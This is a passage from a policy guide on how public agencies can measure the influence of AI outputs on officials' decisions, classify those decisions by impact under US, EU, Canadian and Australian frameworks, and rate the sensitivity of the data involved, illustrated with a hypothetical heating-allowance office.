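Laboratory studies have also found modest effects. In one study cited in *Man and machine*, participants changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing algorithmic advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Each person identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated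 than the public's. Military training may explain the difference, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to training, and fewer than half of the cadets they contacted completed the survey. They also cite an earlier review, which found that people over-rely on a tool more often when it is consistently accurate, so its rare mistakes may be harder to catch.

Other research has found that algorithms do influence officials. Lee and colleagues describe a study of sentencing in Virginia, where higher risk scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, although judges were lenient with young defendants and used the scores less over time. Overriding a tool does not always improve a decision. Child welfare workers in one study were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, but judges in Kentucky overrode the recommended bail terms to impose harsher conditions more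 often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

The evidence doesn't support a general assumption in either direction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that over-reliance on automated outputs persists with new AI tools, and that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. The field studies above tested scores and recommendations, but officials may treat a written summary differently if they read it instead of the file. An agency therefore has to measure what its own staff do with the AI's output.

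### Measuring the weight of an output

To judge how far the AI's output determines a decision, an agency can measure how often officials override it, how long they spend on each case, whether they see the evidence behind the output, and how often the outcome changes when the output is withheld. The first three measurements come from system logs. The fourth needs a small trial in which the tool makes a recommendation on every case but the system hides it from the official in a random half of them.

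Suppose the heating office runs this trial on two kinds of recommended refusal. For each kind, officials see the recommendation in 500 cases and do not see it in another 500:

| Measurement | Income too high | Proof of address not good enough |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that officials saw and overrode | 10 of 500 (2%) | 10 of 500 (2%) |
| Median time per case, recommendation visible | 14 minutes | 2 minutes |
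| Cases where officials opened the evidence, recommendation visible | 480 of 500 (96%) | 90 of 500 (18%) |
| Refusals, recommendation visible | 490 of 500 (98%) | 490 of 500 (98%) |
| Refusals, recommendation hidden | 480 of 500 (96%) | 350 of 500 (70%) |
| Difference in refusals | 2 percentage points | 28 percentage points |

The override rate is 2% in both columns, but the tool's influence differs greatly between them. On income, officials reach almost the same results without the tool, and a two-point gap could be due to chance in a sample of this size. On proof of address, seeing the recommendation adds about 28 refusals per 100 cases, or between 24 and 32 after allowing for chance. This is strong evidence that the output is a principal basis for those refusals.

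A low override rate alone therefore can't show whether careful officials are agreeing with an accurate tool or approving whatever appears on the screen. It also doesn't show whether they override the right cases. If the tool is wrong in ten of the 500, ten overrides could correct every error, or could reverse ten sound recommendations and let every error through. An experiment that Lee and colleagues cite found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

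The other measurements have weaknesses too. A two-minute decision may have been an easy one, and an official can open a document without reading it. Officials who know they are in a trial may take more care than usual. The difference in refusals can understate the tool's influence, because a recommendation may push one official towards refusing and irritate another into granting, and the two effects cancel out. The office should run the same trial on claims that the tool recommends granting, or it will miss errors that nobody thinks to question.

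Even if the trial found no difference, that would not settle the legal test. An official who read only the AI's summary might have made the same decision from the full file, but still based the actual decision on the summary alone. The trial result has to be read together with the record of whether officials saw the evidence.

Some agencies will hesitate to withhold an output from a real case. Lee and colleagues thought it would be unethical to show officers a deliberately less favourable score for some applicants, so they chose between two equally good models. Hiding a recommendation is easier to defend where the claimant gets the same human review as before the office bought the tool. It would be wrong where the output might prevent serious harm, for example by warning that a child is in danger. In such cases, a second official can decide a copy of the case without seeing the output, and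 the agency can compare the two results while the first decision stands. Deciding 200 copies at 15 minutes each would take 50 hours.

Neither OMB nor the Court of Justice has set a figure at which influence becomes decisive. The heating office could set its own limits before it sees any results. For example, it might treat an output as a principal basis if the difference exceeds five points, or if officials open the evidence in fewer than nine cases in ten. Those numbers are somewhat arbitrary, but writing them down first stops a manager from choosing a limit that the tool already meets. Until the office has measurements, it should treat any use in a presumed category as high-impact, since OMB leaves it to the agency to show otherwise.

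## Classifying decisions as routine, significant or high-impact

After the heating office has worked out how strongly the tool's output influences each decision, it has to judge how much each decision can affect people. It should keep the two judgments separate, because refusing the allowance is a high-impact decision whether a person or the tool makes it. Some Canadian departments have mixed the two in their published assessments, and tools that inform very serious decisions have received low ratings.

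### Six criteria and a rule

The office can judge a decision's effect with six questions:

| Criterion | Test question | Example from the heating office |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | What is the worst that a mistake could plausibly do to someone? | A wrong refusal leaves a household without heating. |
| Legal effect | Does the decision change what someone is entitled to, owes or may do, or have an equally serious effect in practice? | Closing a held claim ends the household's chance of payment, although the law does not mention closure. |
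| Reversibility | Can the office put the person back where they would have been, including losses along the way? | Arrears replace the money but not the weeks without heating. |
| Duration | How long does the person live with the mistake? | A wrong hold lasts five days if a clerk reviews it, and may never end if nobody does. |
| People affected | Could the mistake fall on people who are less able to bear or challenge it? | A claimant who cannot read the office's letter may miss the deadline for an appeal. |
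| Scale | How many mistakes does the office make in a year, and do the same people suffer them? | The tool wrongly holds 1,000 claims a year. |

The question about legal effect comes from data protection law. The GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made by software alone if it has a legal or similarly significant effect. The Future of Privacy Forum (2022), a think tank, traces this provision through a 1995 EU directive to a French law of the late 1970s, so the test is much older than current AI. Because the test includes "similarly significant" effects, an inventory that uses it can cover outcomes with no formal legal effect, such as a closed claim.

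The office should ask separately whether a decision's effects can be reversed and how long they last, because the two are easy to confuse. A ten-minute mistake in dispatching an ambulance may be irreversible, while a pension wrongly stopped for eight months may be repaid in full. An earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a scored questionnaire, described decisions with little impact as reversible and brief, and those with very high impact as irreversible and perpetual, but many decisions fit neither description.

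The line between routine and significant decisions is harder to draw than the line between significant and high-impact ones. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which sets the rules for AI in the federal government, published useful wording in an earlier pilot. For harm to people's access to services, its *Risk consequence rating advice* rates a consequence as insignificant if it causes brief inconvenience but no actual barrier. A short-term barrier that staff remove once they find it is rated one step higher, even if it affects only some people. The heating office could draw its line in the same place and stop treating a decision as routine if a mistake could block a claimant's access to the allowance, even briefly.

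The answers lead to a class in four steps:

1. The office classes a decision as high-impact if it has a legal, binding or otherwise serious effect, or a material effect that ordinary review could not fully correct.
2. It classes any other decision with a material effect on someone as significant.
3. It classes a decision as routine only if it has no such effect and its errors are small, soon noticed and fully reversible.
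4. It then considers scale, which can raise a class but never lower it.

The most serious answer determines the class, because mild answers to five questions don't reduce the harm identified in the sixth. If staff can't answer a question, they use the higher class until they can.

Suppose an office uses a tool to choose the language of each letter it sends to claimants. For most letters, a claimant who gets the wrong language can ring and ask for another copy. But a claimant who gets a refusal notice has one month to appeal, and may not realise what the letter is until they have lost that right. The office should therefore make separate entries for acknowledgements, where the choice of language can be routine, and refusal notices, where it is high-impact.

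### Why scale matters

An agency that makes 2 million small decisions a year and gets 1% of them wrong makes 20,000 errors, or about 55 a day. An official looking at any one of them might see only a minor mistake, such as a letter sent to the wrong desk.

Rare consequences become almost certain when a tool handles enough cases. Suppose a tool misdirects 1% of the letters it sorts, and one in 200 of those is a request for an emergency payment, where the delay does real harm. An office that receives 2 million letters a year would harm about 100 people a year, while an office that receives 2,000 would harm about one person every ten years. The small office might reasonably classify the sorting as routine, at least until it sees such a case, but the large office can't, because it knows the harm will happen.

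Scale also affects the "significant" class, which depends on ordinary review being able to correct mistakes. If a clerk needs 15 minutes to correct each error, correcting 20,000 errors a year takes 5,000 hours, or about three full-time jobs. An office with one clerk for this work will leave most of the errors uncorrected, so it should class the decision as high-impact until it has hired more people or reduced the number of errors.

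An overall error rate can hide differences between groups of people as well as between kinds of refusal. Suppose 100,000 of the 2 million decisions concern people whose documents are in a foreign language, and half of the errors occur in those decisions. The error rate for these people is 10%, compared with about 0.5% for everyone else.

Being rare does not make a decision less serious. A child protection office may remove only ten children from their homes in a year, but each removal is high-impact.

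### A definition with a list of presumptions

Governments have built three main kinds of classification system. The US federal government uses a definition and a list. In M-25-21, OMB names six things that the effect of a high-impact use may concern:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- access to critical government resources or services
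- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including high-value property and sensitive or classified government information

The first three apply to organisations as well as individuals, so refusing a loan to a small company can count. The last can apply even if a decision affects nobody directly.

OMB also lists 15 purposes that it presumes to be high-impact, subject to the principal-basis test. They fall into seven rough groups:

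| Group | Purposes presumed high-impact |
|---|---|
| Physical safety | Safety-critical functions of infrastructure, emergency services, food safety and traffic control; movements of robots and vehicles that could seriously injure people; attack and active defence; hazardous chemicals and biological agents; design and testing of equipment and public works whose failure would be dangerous |
| Health | Medical functions of devices, diagnosis and treatment, allocation of care under public insurance, and control of insurance costs |
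| Policing and security | Law enforcement uses such as identifying suspects or forecasting crime; access to government facilities; biometric identification of people in public spaces |
| Borders and trade | Risk assessments of foreign nationals who seek entry; sanctions and export controls |
| Speech and language | Blocking or limiting protected speech; translation that is legally binding or directly informs a decision |
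| Benefits and services | Applications for critical services and benefits, continued eligibility, fraud detection and penalties |
| Federal employment | Hiring, pay, promotion, performance management, discipline and dismissal |

The main advantage of this design is that it settles the obvious cases before anyone argues about their severity. An official who runs a benefits tool doesn't have to estimate severity or add up points, but must justify any exception in writing. The heating office could use the list in its own inventory by treating every decision in a listed category as high-impact by default.

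The definition is less helpful for uses that are not on the list. It contains no separate test of reversibility, duration or scale, and "material" and "significant" could cover many effects. Officials may also assume that anything missing from the list is safe, though OMB warns that the list is not exhaustive. Education appears in the definition but no longer has its own category on the list. A tool that decides which pupils a federally run school admits would therefore probably be high-impact, but there would be no presumption to alert the official responsible.

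### The European list and its exemptions

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, also combines a list with grounds for exemption from it. Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics; critical infrastructure; education; employment; essential private and public services; law enforcement; migration, asylum and border control; and justice and democratic processes. Each area contains specific uses. One is evaluating people's eligibility for essential public benefits, and granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming those benefits. This would very likely cover the heating tool's recommended refusals.

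Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, including because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The article sets out four situations in which this can apply:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
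- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, whichever of these tasks it performs. Under EU law, profiling means using software to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their economic situation or behaviour. Converting claim forms into a standard layout would probably qualify as a narrow procedural task. But a tool that predicts which claimants are likely to be ineligible probably profiles them, so it would stay high-risk even if the office described its predictions as preparatory work for a clerk.

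These exemptions are easier to apply and check than the American principal-basis test because they are more specific. But the provider, usually the company that sells the system, assesses whether an exemption applies. It may not know that an office has started using the output to close claims, so the agency still needs its own list of decisions.

Under the 2024 text of the Act, the Annex III obligations would apply from 2 August 2026, but high-risk systems already on the market and intended for public authorities had until 2 August 2030. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Annex III obligations to 2 December 2027 at the latest. An agency in the EU should take its deadline from the current consolidated text, since guides from 2024 and 2025 may give an outdated one.

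### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada replaces the yes-or-no answer with a score. In the edition of May 2026, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. The share of those points that a project receives determines its level:

| Level | Meaning | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little to no impact | 0–25% |
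| II | Moderate impact | 26–50% |
| III | High impact | 51–75% |
| IV | Very high impact | 76–100% |

The questions fall into six areas, and the Secretariat has changed their weights. The earlier edition had 51 questions and 126 points:

| Area | Points, earlier edition | Points, 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 27 | 22 |
| System | 0 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 6 | 15 |
| Decision | 7 | 8 |
| Impact | 42 | 52 |
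| Data | 44 | 55 |
| Total | 126 | 169 |

The decision and its impact together account for 60 of the 169 points, so a project with full marks in both areas and none elsewhere scores 35.5%, which is only Level II. To reach Level III, it needs at least 26 or 27 more points (depending on rounding) from areas such as the source of its data or the design of its algorithm. A tool with grave effects would nearly always get some of these points, since it would probably use personal data. Even so, the share of points for effects on people has fallen slightly, from 39% in the earlier edition to 35.5%, and data alone now carries more points than impact.

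A second set of 41 questions, worth 77 points, covers the steps a department has taken to mitigate the risks. A department that earns at least 80% of those points (62) can deduct 15% from its raw risk score. For example, a project with a raw score of 95, or 56% of the available points, is at Level III. The deduction lowers its score to 80.75, or 48%, which moves it to Level II. The same happens to any raw score from 87 to 99. The drop removes the Level III requirement that an official make the final decision.

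The deduction applies to mitigation measures that a department reports in the questionnaire. The Secretariat also states that putting mitigation measures in place "does not alter the impact level assigned to a project", but this refers to measures that the directive requires after the questionnaire has produced a level. A department completes the questionnaire at the design stage and again before launch, so required measures that it adopts in between may still earn points the second time.

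The deduction for safeguards gives departments a reason to build audit trails and appeal routes early, but an audit trail does not make a wrong refusal less serious for the household. An agency should record its safeguards separately, without changing the class. Otherwise, good safeguards can lower the class and remove the requirement for some other safeguards.

The Secretariat tells departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. This is harder to defend, because a team may get the lowest impact level as a result of knowing little about its own system.

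### What three published assessments show

Canadian departments have published questionnaires that show how the scoring works in practice, and three of them fit the earlier 126-point scale. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), from the federal immigration department, cover tools that sort work permit applications and approve the eligibility of routine applicants. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* concern software that finds images of child abuse on seized devices and flags them for investigators. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describe a model that predicts whether recalculating an old employment insurance claim would change the benefit.

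| Tool | Raw score | Share of 126 | Level | Points for the five effects | Points for data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work permits | 52 | 41% | II | 5 | 22 |
| Child abuse images | 39 | 31% | II | 5 | 17 |
| Employment insurance | 30 | 24% | I | 5 | 18 |

The five effects are on rights, on equality and dignity, on health, on economic interests and on the environment. All three departments chose "little to no impact" for every one, which earns one point each. A tool that helps to find abused children therefore scored the same as one that sorts old insurance claims on the questions closest to the purpose of the assessment. In each case, data contributed at least three times as many points as these questions.

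Elsewhere on the form, the immigration department said the stakes of the decisions were very high, but it rated the effects as low because the tools can only approve an applicant's eligibility. They cannot refuse anyone or recommend a refusal, and officers make every final decision. This is a fair point about the tools, whose mistakes are more likely to delay a permit than to cause its refusal. Each effect question appears to carry at most four points, so even rating the permit decision as "very high impact" on everything except the environment would have added only 12. The total would have been 64 of 126, or 50.8%, which falls between the brackets for Level II and Level III.

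The police explanation is weaker. An average case contains more than 3 million files, and the police wrote that delays in reviewing them leave children in abusive situations. But they rated the effect on health and well-being as little to none, and described the effects as brief and reversible, on the grounds that the AI is an aid and an investigator makes the final decision. If the software fails to flag a video, the investigator may not see it for weeks. A separate question already covers how far the system automates the decision, so the investigator's role lowered the score there and again under each effect.

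The employment insurance model's score leaves out scale, because no question on the form concerned the number of people affected. The programme generates about 300,000 recalculations a year, and the department uses the model to close those predicted to change nothing. According to the department, the model identifies such claims correctly 90% of the time, and the worst outcome is that someone entitled to a higher benefit doesn't get it. If the department closed 100,000 claims a year and one closure in ten was wrong, it would make 10,000 mistakes a year, though some would hide overpayments rather than money owed to claimants. Staff check a random sample and recalculate a claim if the claimant asks, but claimants who don't know about a mistake have no reason to ask.

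This model also stayed at Level I because of a single answer, in which the department said that its clients were not particularly vulnerable. The police received three points for giving the opposite answer about theirs. Three more points would have taken the insurance model to 33 of 126, or 26%, which is Level II. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) tells outside reviewers to begin by checking a department's answers and confirming the level. But peer review is required only from Level II, so a department that scores itself too low may never undergo the check that would reveal the error.

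Three assessments are a small sample, but the immigration department's other results show a similar lack of variety. IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a parliamentary question, lists seven published assessments, all at Level II. They include one for the tool that sorts overseas visitor visa applications, published in January 2022, and one for a tool that analyses fraud trends. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* explains that the visa model approves the eligibility of routine applicants before an officer assesses whether to admit them. Several of the seven tools do similar work, so some agreement is expected. But Level II covers a quarter of the scale, and the department can't use a rating that every tool shares to decide which to examine first.

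Scoring still has advantages. A long questionnaire makes a team consider issues it might otherwise miss, and publishing the answers lets outsiders find the weak ones. Kaye reports in *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* that the assessments are immigration lawyer William Tao's main public source on systems that affect his clients. The officials who run the process told Kaye that assessments have improved since 2019 and are better when lawyers and subject experts work on them with technical staff. The officials set the points for each question by judging its relative importance. That is a reasonable way to build a questionnaire, but a total of 52 has no meaning beyond those judgments, and a heavy weight in one area can hide a serious answer in another.

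### Australia's risk matrix

Australian agencies rate each risk by its likelihood and consequence and look up the combination in a matrix. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the AI impact assessment tool* (December 2025) supports the current version of the tool. Not every use needs an assessment. The criteria in the Digital Transformation Agency's *1. Basic information* include whether the AI could significantly affect the public without human review, and whether it uses personal, sensitive or security classified information.

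In the Digital Transformation Agency's *3. Inherent risk assessment*, staff choose a likelihood and a consequence for each risk category, such as discrimination or harm to people's access to services, then read the rating from a matrix and explain it in writing. They must consider failure and misuse as well as the intended use, and rate the risk as it stands before their agency adds any new safeguards. The highest rating in any category becomes the rating for the whole use.

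Under the Australian rule, a tool rated low for seven risks and high for discrimination is rated high overall. The Canadian score adds up points, so the seven low answers would largely hide the serious one, which is the score's main weakness. Australian staff who are uncertain or disagree must also choose the higher rating, the opposite of the Canadian rule. One overcautious answer can put a fairly harmless tool through a full assessment. That wastes some staff time, but a rating that is too low can leave a harmful tool without any checks.

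Using likelihood is more of a problem for a decision inventory. Suppose the heating tool wrongly refuses one eligible claimant in 1,000. In a matrix, a low likelihood can offset a serious consequence, so the refusals might get a middling rating. The office might then relax the checks that would reveal whether a software update had raised the error rate to one in 20. A refusal does the same harm to a household at either error rate. Likelihood is useful for deciding how often to test a tool, but the impact class should depend on the consequence. The number of errors still matters, because scale can raise the class.

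Australian agencies also sort their AI by what it does. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix D* has a category for AI that makes, or substantially and directly informs, decisions that could affect someone's rights or interests. This category includes risk scoring and case triage. Routing correspondence falls under workflow automation, and summarising meetings falls under workplace productivity. These labels don't measure how serious a decision is, but they make a good first filter. The heating office could require a written reason before it classes anything in the decision-making category as routine.

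The best starting point for a decision inventory is a list of presumptions like the American one, because a team can't use its answers to avoid the right class in an obvious case. The office can then apply the six criteria to everything else and set the class by the most serious answer, as in Australia. An agency with 200 high-impact decisions and enough staff to examine 20 this year could put them in a sensible order by scoring them, with points for volume, vulnerable claimants and poor data.

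## Classifying the data a decision uses

The impact class records what a wrong decision can do to someone. Data sensitivity measures how much harm would follow if someone exposed or altered the data behind the decision, or if staff could not access it. The heating office should record the two separately, because even a harmless decision can use very sensitive data, and public data can be the basis for a grave one.

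Choosing which desk should receive a letter is a routine decision, but the tool reads the whole letter to make it, and the letter may contain a cancer diagnosis or the address of a women's refuge. The office might also use a tool to work out which districts qualify for emergency payments in cold spells, based on published weather-station readings. That tool reads nothing secret, but a mistake could leave thousands of households without heating money.

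A combined score does not separate the sensitivity of the data from the harm the decision could do. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat gives data 55 of the 169 points in its assessment, so sensitive records can push a harmless project towards the levels at which a person must make the final decision. Requiring a person to decide would not protect the records, and it would add one more reader.

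The two measures overlap when the decision is about who receives information. If a tool picks the wrong address for a letter, a violent man could learn where his former partner now lives. That harm is an effect of the decision, so it counts towards the impact class as well as the data rating.

### The federal security ratings

US agencies already have to rate their data for security under FIPS 199, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004). The standard sets three objectives: confidentiality (only authorised people see the data), integrity (nobody improperly changes or destroys it) and availability (people can reach it when they need it). For each objective, the agency rates the harm a failure would do to its operations, its assets or individuals. The rating is low for a limited adverse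 effect, moderate for a serious one, and high for a severe or catastrophic one, such as loss of life.

These ratings concern security failures, not the harm from a wrong decision made with secure data. The terms are easy to confuse because security staff call the ratings "impact levels", so a system they call "high-impact" may make no high-impact decisions.

NIST's companion guide, SP 800-60, explains how to apply the standard. In its first volume, NIST sets out four steps:

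1. The agency lists every type of information that the system takes in, stores, processes or produces.
2. It gives each type a provisional rating for each of the three objectives.
3. It adjusts those ratings to its own circumstances and writes down why.
4. It takes the highest rating for each objective across all the types, and raises it if the combination of data is more sensitive than its parts. The highest of the three results becomes the system's overall level.

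The provisional ratings usually come from the second volume. There, Stine, Kissel and colleagues (2008), in *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Information Systems to Security Categories*, suggest ratings for well over a hundred types. The heating office's claims system would probably hold at least these four:

| Type of information | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
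| Direct transfers to individuals (the allowance scheme) | Low | Low | Low |
| Income information | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Personal identity and authentication | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Payments | Low | Moderate | Low |
| **Highest rating** | **Moderate** | **Moderate** | **Moderate** |

The system therefore starts at moderate. That seems right in July, but a week's breakdown in January could stop payments to people with no other way to heat their homes. Stine and colleagues accept that interrupting retirement or disability benefits can threaten life in extreme cases and justify a high rating. By the same reasoning, the office could raise availability to high, which would make the whole system high even though its letters are no more confidential than before. The inventory entry should keep all three ratings, because nobody can tell from the overall level whether to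 restrict access or buy a backup server.

The weather readings would be rated differently because they are public. NIST lets an agency mark confidentiality as "not applicable" for public information, but the agency must still rate integrity and availability. Integrity matters here because someone who altered the readings could cut off a whole district.

Taking the highest rating has the same advantage here as it does for impact classes, but a single sensitive type of data raises the level for all the data used with it. An agency can often avoid this by giving the tool less data. If the office sends a claimant's whole file to the tool that checks proof of address, it has to protect the tool at the level required for the most sensitive data in the file, even though the tool needs only part of it.

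Officials who copy the suggested ratings without reading the notes can underrate personal data. Stine and colleagues start from the effect on the agency's ability to do its job, so they suggest a low confidentiality rating for information about delivering health care. They mention only in the exceptions that privacy-protected medical records may need a moderate rating. They treat unemployment compensation and housing assistance the same way.

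The ratings are also old. NIST lists no version of FIPS 199 later than 2004. An early draft revision of the companion guide, NIST's *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Systems to Security Categories* (2024), covers privacy more fully but contains no new suggested ratings. It does illustrate well why the type of data alone can't determine the rating. Three lists might all hold names, addresses and telephone numbers, one for newsletter subscribers, one for people claiming retirement benefits and one for undercover police officers.

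### Data with their own legal rules

Some data carry legal duties whatever rating the agency chooses. NIST requires at least a minimum confidentiality rating for systems holding information under the Privacy Act, the 1974 law on federal records about individuals, and for the tax service's official-use information. The inventory entry should name the law as well as the rating, since the law may restrict a use that good security would otherwise permit. These are some of the main American examples:

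| Data | Rule | What the office should check |
|---|---|---|
| Tax records | Federal law keeps returns, and information from them, confidential unless a statute permits disclosure. | Does the permission cover this use, and the company that runs the AI? |
| Health records | The health privacy law HIPAA binds health plans, most care providers and their contractors. | Is the office bound at all? HIPAA may not cover a medical letter that a claimant sends in, though the Privacy Act may. |
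| Biometric data | There is no general federal statute. Illinois requires companies to get consent before they collect fingerprints or face scans, but exempts government bodies. | Which law, if any, binds the agency and its supplier? |
| Children's school records | Schools that receive federal education funds generally need a parent's consent to disclose them. | Does an exception allow the school to share them with the office? |

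Most of these rules depend on who holds the data, so the same diagnosis can have strong legal protection in a clinic and much less in a benefits office.

European law starts with what the data is about. The GDPR lists special categories: racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, health, and sex life or sexual orientation. An organisation may not process this data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or certain duties under social security law. A separate article covers criminal convictions. Income and debt fall under neither article, so a European office that looked only for special categories would miss the facts its claimants may most want to keep private.

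### What AI adds

A claimant writes that the nurse comes on Mondays and that the machine runs all night. The letter names no illness, but a language model may conclude that someone in the home is on dialysis and include this in a summary. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) cites work by Staab and colleagues showing that language models can infer a writer's age, location and occupation from indirect clues. According to *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026), models can combine weak signals scattered across a text, so deleting obvious identifiers may not be enough. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) notes that this leakage can build up over repeated interactions. The *HearSay Benchmark* (2026) tests whether audio models infer private attributes from the voice alone, which matters to any office that uses AI to transcribe calls.

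An inferred fact can be more sensitive than anything the claimant wrote, and it may also be wrong, since the machine could be an oxygen concentrator. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) treats inferred information as a separate state from collected information, with its own questions about accuracy, legal basis and retention. In Europe, the Court of Justice held in 2022 that data which indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation, such as a partner's name, belong to the special categories. The office therefore has to rate what the tool produces as well as what it reads. US and allied security agencies recommended in 2025 that organisations classify an AI system's inputs and outputs at the same level (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems*, 2025). If the summary mentions dialysis,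 both have to be classified at the level for health data.

Records can also become sensitive when someone combines them. NIST warned of this in SP 800-60, well before language models made it easy. Suppose the heating office removes the names from its 20,000 claims but keeps the district, year of birth and type of heating. With 50 districts, 60 birth years and 5 types of heating, there are 15,000 combinations. If claimants were spread across them at random, about 5,300 would have a unique combination. Real claimants cluster, so the number would probably be lower, but a neighbour who knew those three facts could still pick out many of them. *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Lermen and colleagues in which AI agents identified pseudonymous people from their online writing at scale. If the office joins the claims to another agency's records, data-matching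 law may also apply.

Prompts and logs are a more ordinary and probably more common problem. *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* notes that prompts, uploaded documents, retrieved text and conversation logs in government systems may all contain sensitive information, even when nobody is training a model. If the heating tool receives the full file each time it routes a letter, checks for missing documents and recommends an outcome, and the system logs every prompt, 20,000 claims leave 60,000 extra copies of the files. Stine and colleagues rate the confidentiality of stored records at least as high as that of the most sensitive information in them, so the logs need the same protection as the files. Agents that remember past work add another store of data, and *Hidden Risks of Jev* describes research in which Wang and colleagues recovered private information from an agent's memory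 just by querying it.

The supplier may keep copies too. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, found that business customers could get contracts under which the provider retained nothing, while consumer accounts had much weaker terms. On some consumer accounts, giving one answer a thumbs-down could let the provider train on the whole conversation. A clerk who pastes a claim into a personal account therefore loses control of it. The provider may also keep chats that users delete. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve deleted consumer chats, though the order did not cover customers with zero-retention contracts.

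Finally, a model can reveal the data that its developers trained it on. *Hidden Risks of Jev* summarises two kinds of attack. One tests whether a particular record was in the training data, and the other extracts memorised text, which has included personal information word for word. OMB tells agencies to assess this risk, and recommends contract terms that stop a supplier from training its commercial products on agency data without express permission. The danger is greatest for an office that trains a model on its old case files. If an office instead buys a ready-made model and bars the supplier from training on its data, the logs deserve attention first. Mireshghallah and Li also complain that privacy research concentrates on too few risks. Of the 1,322 papers they reviewed from 2016 to 2025, 92% dealt with memorised training data or with cryptographic protection of chats, and less than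 8% with inference, leaks through agents and the gathering of scattered facts. Those figures don't measure harm, but an agency that takes its list of risks from the literature could easily give too little attention to the less-studied ones.

### What the rating controls

A data rating should determine where the model runs, who sees its outputs and what the office keeps. It should generally not determine who takes the decision:

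| Question | Routing a letter that may mention an illness | Choosing districts from weather readings |
|---|---|---|
| Where may the model run? | Only on systems approved for medical letters | On any service that protects the readings from tampering |
| Who may see the output? | The team that receives the letter | Anyone |
| What does the office keep? | The routing result and a reference to the letter, without a second copy | The readings, the calculation and the result |
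| Who decides? | The tool, because the decision is routine | An official, because the decision is high-impact |

European law is an exception to the last row. The GDPR puts tighter limits on fully automated decisions that rely on special-category data, so the kind of data can affect whether a person must make the decision.

Retention is harder because the two measures conflict. Sensitive data is safest when the office deletes it early, but a claimant who appeals against a refusal needs to know what the tool read. For high-impact decisions, the office can log the output, the version of the tool and a reference to each document, and leave the documents in the claim file. This works only if nobody can alter or delete those documents before the appeal deadline has passed.

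### Does this duplicate other assessments?

Privacy and security staff may object that they have already done this work. Federal systems have FIPS 199 ratings, many also have privacy assessments, and a third review could waste time or produce a conflicting answer. OMB tells agencies to use existing governance processes where they can and to avoid adding bureaucracy.

The objection is right that staff shouldn't repeat the analysis, but the entry can refer to the existing assessments instead. Staff copy the three ratings, name any special law, and give the reference and date of each assessment. At ten minutes an entry, 40 entries would take less than seven hours. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat similarly encourages teams to check with their privacy office that existing privacy assessments cover the system's use of personal information.

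A pointer alone is not enough, because those assessments usually cover a whole system or programme. The heating office's claims system may have a moderate rating that fits the claim files but was set without considering the dialysis note in a summary or the 60,000 logged prompts. For each decision, staff should check whether the assessment covers what the tool infers, combines and stores. If the assessment is older than the tool, they should write "not covered" in the entry and ask the privacy or security team to extend the assessment.

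## Checking what the law allows to be automated

The impact class and the data rating both measure harm, but neither shows whether the law lets software take the decision. A tax office may lawfully automate assessments that cost people thousands, while a much smaller matter may need an official's judgement. The heating office therefore checks every entry for statutory constraints, the legal rules on who or what may take a decision, on what evidence, and with what notice or appeal. Staff can ask five questions, in this order:

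| Question | What staff look for | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the power, and may they delegate it? | The section that creates the power, the delegation, and any clause on computer programs | Without a power, neither an official nor a program can act. |
| Does the law leave discretion? | Words such as "may", "hardship" or "good cause" | Someone has to choose between lawful outcomes. |
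| What evidence must the decision maker weigh? | The facts the law makes relevant, and who has to prove them | A program can't weigh evidence that it never receives. |
| Does the law require notice, reasons, a hearing or an appeal? | Waiting periods, the content of letters, appeal deadlines | The system may have to stop and wait, or explain itself. |
| Does any law authorise or forbid automation? | Benefit law, data protection law and AI law | A general rule may block what the benefit law permits. |

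The order saves work. If the office has no power to close a claim, nobody needs to ask whether software may close it.

### Who holds the power

Statutes usually give a power to a minister or agency head, who can't decide every case. Other provisions therefore let them delegate the power to officials, but a clause that allows delegation to "officers" doesn't obviously cover a computer program.

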